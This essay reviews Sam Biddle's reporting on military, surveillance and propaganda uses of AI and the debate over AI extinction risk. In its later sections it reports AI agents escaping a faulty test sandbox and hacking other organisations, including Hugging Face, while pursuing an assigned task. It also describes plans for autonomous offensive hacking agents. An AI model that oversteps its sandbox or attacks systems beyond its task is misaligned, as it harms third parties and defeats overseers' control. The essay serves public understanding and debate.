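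The reports give stronger reason to doubt that Google could vouch for how Israel used its software. In January 2021, three months before Google won the contract, staff warned that the company would have "very limited visibility" into that use. Google could not restrict what kinds of information the defence ministry or Shin Bet moved to the cloud, and customers could use the services for anything that was legal under the laws that applied to them. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google had hired to vet the deal, recommended withholding AI tools from the Israeli military. Google made its full set of AI tools available, and expected the project to bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027.

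Some of this is ordinary, since no defence ministry would hire a cloud company that could read its files, and most businesses wouldn't either. But Nimbus also limits what Google can do after it learns of an abuse. A second internal report warned that Israel could extend the contract to 23 years "with limited ability for Google to walk away", and that the government's requirements overrode Google's terms where the two conflicted. Google must resist foreign governments' requests for the data. According to a summary by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, the Guardian later reported that Google and Amazon had also agreed to alert Israel, through signals hidden in payments, if they gave its data to a foreign court.

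Google answered Biddle's questions with a statement it had given for another article. The statement, which ended "Nothing has changed," cited an acceptable-use policy that Israel must obey. The second internal report read that policy as a ban on things like computer viruses and sexual images, and therefore rated the risk of a breach as relatively low.

### What Israel has done with it

Biddle's Nimbus documents show which tools Israel could use, how little the contract restricted that use, and, in Amazon's case, some of what Israel bought. None of them ties a Google or Amazon product to a particular strike or arrest.

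Other reporters have found better evidence of military use. Responsible Statecraft quotes a 2024 investigation by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, which reported that the army had used Amazon's servers to store some intelligence from its mass surveillance of Gaza's population. An Israeli officer, Racheli Dembinsky, confirmed that the army was using civilian companies' cloud storage and AI services in the war, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon, Google & Microsoft fuel Israeli military aggression*. But the system she called a "weapons platform" was her unit's own cloud, which included an application for marking bombing targets and ran on internal military servers.

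There is less evidence about Google. Engadget's *Google reportedly made sure Israel's military had access to its AI tools* recounts a Washington Post finding that Google employees repeatedly asked for more access to the company's AI on the Israeli military's behalf after the Hamas attacks of October 7, 2023. The requests are hard to reconcile with Google's statement, but they don't show what the military did with the access. The military reportedly used Google Photos to identify Palestinians in Gaza, but that is a consumer product, so its use is weak evidence about Nimbus.

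Wes Bryant, a former US Air Force targeting expert, told Biddle that Amazon could not deny being complicit in killing "even if they don't fully know what everything is used for". The claim is more persuasive for Rafael, whose whole business is weapons, than for the Israeli government, which also runs schools and hospitals through Nimbus. Lawyers Biddle consulted said liability could depend on whether a company knew, or should have known, that its product would help commit crimes. Google's own warnings might count against it, although courts have almost no precedent for treating a software supplier as an accomplice to atrocities.

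### Invented people

Biddle's reports on online deception rely on weaker documents, because these only list what the US military would like to have. The first report, *U.S. Special Forces Want to Use Deepfakes for Psy-Ops* (The Intercept, 2023), describes a procurement document that Special Operations Command, which oversees America's elite military units, updated in October 2022. In a new section, the command asked for help with "influence operations, digital deception, communication disruption, and disinformation campaigns". It wanted "next generation" deepfakes, meaning realistic fake videos made with machine learning, and a way to take over internet-connected household devices to learn which messages local people might accept. The command did not respond to Biddle.

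A more detailed request followed two years later. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Wants to Use AI to Create Deepfake Internet Users* (2024) describes a 76-page wish list from Joint Special Operations Command, the part of the organisation that handles its most secret missions. The command wanted software to create fake people who look human, each with several facial expressions, photos good enough for a government identity card, and "selfie video" with a matching fake background and sound. It also wanted social media companies' algorithms to be unable to detect any of it. Biddle's article includes no response from the command, and neither story establishes that anyone built or bought the tools.

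The US military had already run cruder online deception campaigns. In 2022 Meta and Twitter took down a network of fake accounts linked to US Central Command, some with computer-generated profile pictures. In 2024 Reuters exposed a US military campaign that used fake accounts to undermine foreign confidence in China's Covid vaccine.

Biddle mainly accuses the US government of hypocrisy. The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency called synthetic media a growing challenge in September 2023, and US officials regularly condemn Russia and China for using it. Heidy Khlaaf said of the fake personas that "there are no legitimate use cases besides deception", and expected other militaries to feel free to do the same.

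Major John Tramazzo, an Army lawyer who once advised Joint Special Operations Command, examined the charge for the Modern War Institute at West Point after the 2023 article. He thought it "not entirely scandalous" that the command was exploring the technology. The law of armed conflict allows deception, he wrote, so an army might fake videos of a commander to make the enemy think he is in several places at once. He argued that outside armed conflict the military should tell the truth, because the damage deception does to American credibility outweighs any benefit.

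This is a good answer to Khlaaf, since deceiving an enemy in battle can save lives. But making it also means conceding a large part of Biddle's case, because nothing he quotes from either wish list limits the tools to wartime. The 2024 entry does include a purpose milder than propaganda, to "gather information from public online forums". An officer who reads a militant forum under a false name is doing traditional undercover work, and the invented face only improves the cover. However, nobody outside the command can tell whether it would limit the tools to that use.

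### The Pentagon-linked news sites

*These Middle Eastern News Sites Are Actually U.S. Government Propaganda Operations* (Biddle, April 2026) identified two outlets, Al-Fassel in Arabic and Pishtaz News in Farsi, that published favourable coverage of the American war on Iran and the Trump administration's plans for Gaza. Their "About" pages disclose funding "from the budget of the United States Government" without naming the military. The Intercept found the same notice, word for word, on older sites that had once named Central Command as their sponsor.

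Renée DiResta, a Georgetown researcher who co-wrote the 2022 study of the fake accounts, followed up after Biddle asked her for comment. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026), published by the legal and security site Lawfare, describes seven sites that appear to be built on the same code and are aimed at readers from Latin America to Ukraine and the Philippines. General Dynamics Information Technology, a contractor, was running Google ads for all seven and for a site that openly belongs to Central Command. The contractor also ran the Pentagon's first network of such sites, which began around 2008. DiResta notes that the advertising does not prove who orders or edits the articles.

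The sites seem to have bought their audience. Their main accounts on X drew more than 67 million views, over 56 million of them on 227 Spanish-language posts by one outlet, Entorno Diario. Its English account posted similar material 135 times and got 2,426 views in total.

Entorno Diario was also mostly accurate. DiResta recovered 553 of its articles. About 70 percent mentioned China, and none seemed to show China's role in Latin America in a good light. She checked 42 closely, with help from two language models, and found one major factual error. The slant came from selection and placement. One article linked a stabbing in Bogotá to a Chinese company's delay in building a hospital, because an ambulance had to take the victim to a hospital further away.

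Readers on X often asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether the posts were true. In the replies DiResta reviewed, Grok checked individual claims but never identified the outlet as American government media. Readers would have learned little from those answers about why they were seeing so many negative posts about China.

DiResta's evidence suggests that the military now relies less on fake people to spread its message. It doesn't rule them out, because researchers would miss a persona that met the 2024 specification. The clearly identified uses of AI so far are more mundane. Either Al-Fassel or Pishtaz used a computer-generated newsreader on Instagram. In June 2026 The Intercept exposed La Tilde, a site for Latin American readers with much of its text written by a language model, and a defence official confirmed that Special Operations Command South runs it, according to The Context's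 *The Pentagon's AI Propaganda Machine* (2026).

### Searching for loiterers

Biddle has also reported on surveillance technology sold to police departments and border agencies in the United States. Flock Safety sells cameras that read the licence plates of passing cars and record details such as make and model. Police can search the resulting database across the country. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reported that an AI feature called FreeForm also finds people from a written description, such as "person on skateboard". Other features flag cars that often travel together, which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) says lets police "generate suspicion" where they had none.

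Officers running a search in Flock pick a type of offence from a menu. In *Cops Are Using Flock to Spy on People*, Biddle (2026) counted more than 1,200 searches under "Curfew/Loitering/Vagrancy Violations" in records from the police in Plano, Illinois, most of them without a case number. Police in LaGrange, Georgia, searched more than 15,000 camera networks because someone had been "lingering at a stop sign around midnight". Another search, which Tennessee officials traced to a state intelligence centre, concerned a "suspicious person at planned protest site".

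Readers can infer almost nothing about Plano from this number, because a nationwide search leaves an entry in the log of every town whose cameras it covers. One search by a Georgia department covered 6,098 networks, including Plano's. The national total must be at least 1,200 and is probably much higher, since many searches would not have included Plano's cameras. Biddle does not report the total number of searches in the log, so loitering could be a common reason or a rare one. The menu also combines three offences, and an officer in a hurry may pick whichever option looks closest.

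Flock did not respond to Biddle. Its executives say the cameras rescue children and catch rapists, and police can cite real cases. Investigators used plate readers after a couple in Sycamore, Illinois, were found dead at home with their car missing, the county sheriff told Shaw Local (*As license plate readers expand in northern Illinois*, 2026). Police elsewhere in the state call the system invaluable, but a former Wisconsin deputy allegedly used it to stalk his girlfriend (Johnson and Hempel-Edgers, *Police say Flock is invaluable*, 2026).

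A network that can find a murder suspect's car can find anyone's, so the argument is about who may search it and for what. Flock is better placed to set limits than Google is in Israel, because Flock runs the database and wrote the menu, and it could delete the loitering category at any time. Illinois has tried to impose limits by law. Its secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, said Flock broke that law by giving federal border officers access to the state's camera data, according to Capitol News Illinois. After earlier audits in the state, Flock Safety (2025) said it had taken "decisive steps" to address the concerns. *How many Flock cameras are in Illinois?* (Jackson, 2026) cites an estimate that the state now has more than 5,300 AI plate-reading cameras.

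### Autonomous border towers

Congress has made AI a condition of funding for surveillance towers at the border. The tax and spending law that President Trump signed on July 4, 2025 provides about $6 billion for border technology, but none of it can go to towers unless US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has tested and accepted them as "autonomous". The law uses the word to mean that software can detect, identify and track "items of interest" and adjust the system without continuous human control. Such towers use radar, thermal and ordinary cameras to follow targets over long distances, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, so no agent has to watch a screen.

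CBP confirmed to Biddle that only towers made by Anduril, a weapons company, qualified under the law's definition at the time. The Intercept's *Trump's Big Beautiful Gift to Anduril* (2025) presents this as a near-monopoly written into law. The definition reads like Anduril's sales material, and the company's founder has raised money for Trump. But Biddle has no document showing that Anduril influenced the wording, and rivals can qualify by passing the same tests. Anduril did not reply.

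At least one other large company was already helping to bring AI to the border. In April 2025, The Intercept's *Google Is Helping the Trump Administration Deploy AI Along the Mexican Border* reported from contract documents that Google's cloud was part of a plan to add machine learning to older towers. The upgrade covers 50 towers, with up to 100 cameras that would automatically detect people and vehicles, according to the Latin Times. In 2020, the head of Google's cloud business had assured employees that it was "not working on any projects associated with immigration enforcement at the southern border".

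Supporters say towers are cheaper and more humane than a wall. Critics doubt that the towers work and object to where CBP puts them, because many overlook homes as well as desert. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the tower programme had failed to address all six of its main privacy protections, including a rule against collecting more personal information than necessary.

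The EFF reported in April 2026 that CBP had asked San Clemente, a Californian city well north of the border, for permission to put an Anduril tower on a ridge above most of its houses. The agency said it wanted to watch for boats. City officials proposed an agreement that would forbid CBP to surveil neighbourhoods, but the agency rejected it, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026).

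## Biddle's argument that fear of AI extinction overlooks military use

In September 2026, the month The Intercept published its stories on the Pentagon contracts, much of the technology industry was worrying instead that AI could wipe out humanity. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one, had broken into other organisations' networks during internal tests. On September 8 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, Coxon's former colleague at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of AI exterminating humanity at over 10 percent.

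In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, published on September 28, 2026, Biddle argues that people are worrying about the wrong danger. He says the break-ins showed software veering off course, like a guided missile in a disastrous demonstration, and that observers were wrong to read "bad intentions" into them. He finds the predicted routes to extinction vague, such as AI helping to create a new biological weapon or thousands of agents somehow hacking all vital infrastructure at once. Meanwhile, a chatbot's mistake had nearly led the US military to seize a Chinese ship, which Biddle thinks "could have genuinely led to the extinction of the species". He therefore thinks anyone who wants to know whether AI will end humanity should ask the Pentagon.

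### The false report about a Chinese ship

Four anonymous sources told the story of the ship to CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) for *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting on the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and answered that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into an intelligence report, which circulated widely in the military, as Ornedo (2026) recounts in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*.

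The military prepared to intercept the ship. Two sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said planes were in the air. Officials looked into the report's origins only just before the operation, according to the CNN passage quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They discovered that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon declined to comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged plans.

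Biddle's headline overstates this evidence. The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one of the four sources. CNN itself wrote only that an operation against a Chinese vessel "could have risked spiraling into an armed conflict". For a nuclear war to follow, the boarding would have had to go ahead, China would have had to respond with force, and both governments would have had to fail to stop the fighting. Extinction would require a nuclear exchange that killed everyone, including people in countries far from the war. This path from a boarding to extinction is also vague, which is a fault Biddle finds in other doomsday scenarios.

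The United States and China have also been through something similar without going to war. In 1993 American intelligence made a mistake of this kind without using a chatbot. American officials insisted that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and the US Navy shadowed it for weeks until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none.

AI mostly adds speed. "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," one of CNN's sources said. Sources also told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools, with no single standard for verifying their output. Hegseth's strategy is to put AI models "directly in the hands of our three million civilian and military personnel", according to a memo quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* (2026). So more analysts will ask chatbots about ships,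 and officials may not always check the answers in time. This is the best part of Biddle's case, and it doesn't depend on how close the US and China came to war.

It also exposes a gap in the existing safeguards. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the power to decide to launch a nuclear war, according to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*. The chatbot had no such power, and people made every decision about the ship based on false information. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a guest commentary published in June 2026, similarly argues that experts and officials worry so much about machines launching nuclear weapons that they neglect more likely dangers.

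The other half of Biddle's headline, that "no one seems to care", is an exaggeration. News sites in several countries retold CNN's story within days, and Raw Story's *‘Truly alarming’: Backlash erupts after false report ‘almost started a war’* (2026) described outrage on social media on the day it appeared. Two days later, American and Chinese officials discussed a system for notifying each other of AI-related incidents, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *US military AI hallucination “almost started a war” with China* (2026). The talks may have been unrelated to CNN's story, but officials in both governments were thinking about the problem.

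### Missiles and malice

Biddle is right that malice isn't needed to explain the break-ins, which were partly due to the test conditions. *AI Almost Started World War III with China* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, after OpenAI had removed guardrails and put the agents in a faulty "sandbox", a test environment meant to be sealed off. This account makes the incident sound more like negligence than the emergence of a malicious AI.

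But most people who fear extinction don't predict malice either. Their usual worry is that a capable system will pursue the goal people gave it by means that nobody wanted. Biddle's own description of the Hugging Face incident fits this worry well, since he says OpenAI's tools cracked the company's servers "to accomplish a task posed to it by engineers". The comparison to a missile that veers off course leaves out that these agents were still pursuing their task when they broke into someone else's computers. A more capable system that failed in the same way could do more damage.

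His complaint about vagueness is harder to judge. An amateur playing a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it, so a forecast can be sound even if the forecaster can't supply the details. The comparison only works if AI would be a far stronger opponent working against us, which Biddle doubts. Vagueness does matter for policy. The Pentagon could order analysts tomorrow to check a chatbot's claims against the original intelligence before sending out a report. It is much less clear what order would stop thousands of agents from "somehow" disabling everything.

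### Whether the labs' fears are convenient

In its contracts, the Pentagon credits AI companies with "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft". Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have stressed risks that benefit the companies, namely an AI arms race and "speculative" existential risks. She thinks companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the dangers of their own products, and wants the public to rely on independent assessments.

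The charge is persuasive about the arms race, because a company that sells AI to the Pentagon gains directly if the Pentagon fears falling behind China. It is less persuasive about extinction. Talk of extinction may make a product sound powerful, but by Biddle's own account the panic also led to calls for an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems and a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to halt AI development, and few companies would choose that kind of publicity.

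Coxon, who was leaving the company, wrote that "this is not a marketing stunt", and Hubinger replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" The simplest explanation is that they mean it. They could still be wrong, and a company can profit from its employees' honest fears. But if the fears are sincere, critics have to address them directly, because the company's interests don't show whether a forecast is wrong. Khlaaf's case for independent assessors still holds. People who fear extinction have at least as much reason to want them, because a company could also play down a danger that threatened its sales.

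### ECHOTRIBBLE

Three weeks after the article on the ship, Biddle published *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), in which the two concerns overlap. The story is based on documents that Army Cyber Command, which runs the US Army's hacking operations, sent to potential contractors. They describe a mainly offensive programme, code-named ECHOTRIBBLE, that would use AI agents to find and "neutralize" targets in adversaries' computer systems. Soldiers have done most of this work until now.

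Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions, including what it would do to prevent accidental damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026). The Army has since picked a bid (Stanciuc, *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, 2026). Nobody outside the Army knows how well such agents would work or how closely people would supervise them.

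Biddle's main reason for alarm is the labs' break-ins. In September he argued that the public was drawing the wrong lesson from them, and in October he treated them as a warning that the Army's agents might do serious damage by mistake. The two articles are consistent, because software that goes off course is dangerous regardless of intent. But "software that goes off course" also fairly describes what AI safety researchers call loss of control, and Biddle's criticism of ECHOTRIBBLE depends on that concern.

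One of the programme's critics in the story is David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal and founder of Evitable, a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development. He called it "incredibly dangerous" to give autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats, and said AI systems had already knowingly attacked computers that were not their intended targets. His fear of advanced AI has hardly distracted him from what the Army is doing, and seems to be why he objects to it.

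Other critics have made the same connection. Vivian Dong works for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped The Intercept sue for the Pentagon contracts. She pointed out that the technology that had been "autonomously hacking websites" weeks earlier was now informing the Pentagon's decisions. Émile Torres, a fierce critic of the AI companies, cites both the ship and the break-ins as reasons to shut AI systems down.

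Military use is also one way people could lose control of AI. An army has reasons to give AI agents permission to attack, to keep their failures secret, and to let them act faster than an officer can follow. Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons, asks in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez how anyone would end "a war that's happening at superhuman speeds". He considers human control of warfare "absolutely essential" to a safe transition to more powerful AI.

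An accident could also start a conflict without any military AI. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* points out that Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it until OpenAI admitted responsibility. If someone used an agent to take down part of the American power grid, officials might blame China before they knew where the attack came from. This could happen without a malicious AI or a careless analyst, and it is hard to say whether it is the kind of danger Biddle warns about or the kind the labs do.

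### Does one fear crowd out the other?

Biddle thinks that talk of extinction diverts attention. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, made a similar argument about the ship in The Guardian, according to Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026). Researchers have tested a version of this claim, which is partly an empirical one.

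Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* in the journal PNAS in 2025. They registered their plans in advance and ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various dangers.

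Participants who read the catastrophic headlines became more concerned about catastrophe, but their concern about immediate harms stayed as high as before. If extinction talk distracted people from those harms, that concern should have fallen. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction to begin with.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, that fear of one danger pushes others out of people's minds. It is weaker evidence against Biddle's version. The main examples of immediate harm were civilian, such as bias and misinformation, and a few headlines in a survey are a poor substitute for weeks of alarm from the labs' own staff. More importantly, a person filling in a survey can rate every danger as serious, while editors have limited space on the front page and congressional committees have limited days for hearings.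 Extinction stories could take space from military ones in the news and in Congress even if no reader became less worried about the military.

There is some evidence on what organisations do, and it mostly counts against Biddle. The Future of Life Institute, which has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, funded the Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025), a report on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. Anthropic, where Hubinger works, lost its Pentagon business after refusing to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. These examples show that an organisation can be concerned about both extinction and military use, but they don't establish how common this is.

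The evidence from legislation is less clear. A halt to AI development like the one Sanders proposes would also hold back the models the Pentagon buys, unless the law exempted them, but a kill switch might not stop an analyst from believing a chatbot. Testing Biddle's claim properly would require counting news stories, hearings and bills on military AI before and after the panic of September 2026. Even then the result would be hard to interpret, because alarm about rogue AI may partly explain why so many outlets picked up a story about a chatbot and a ship.
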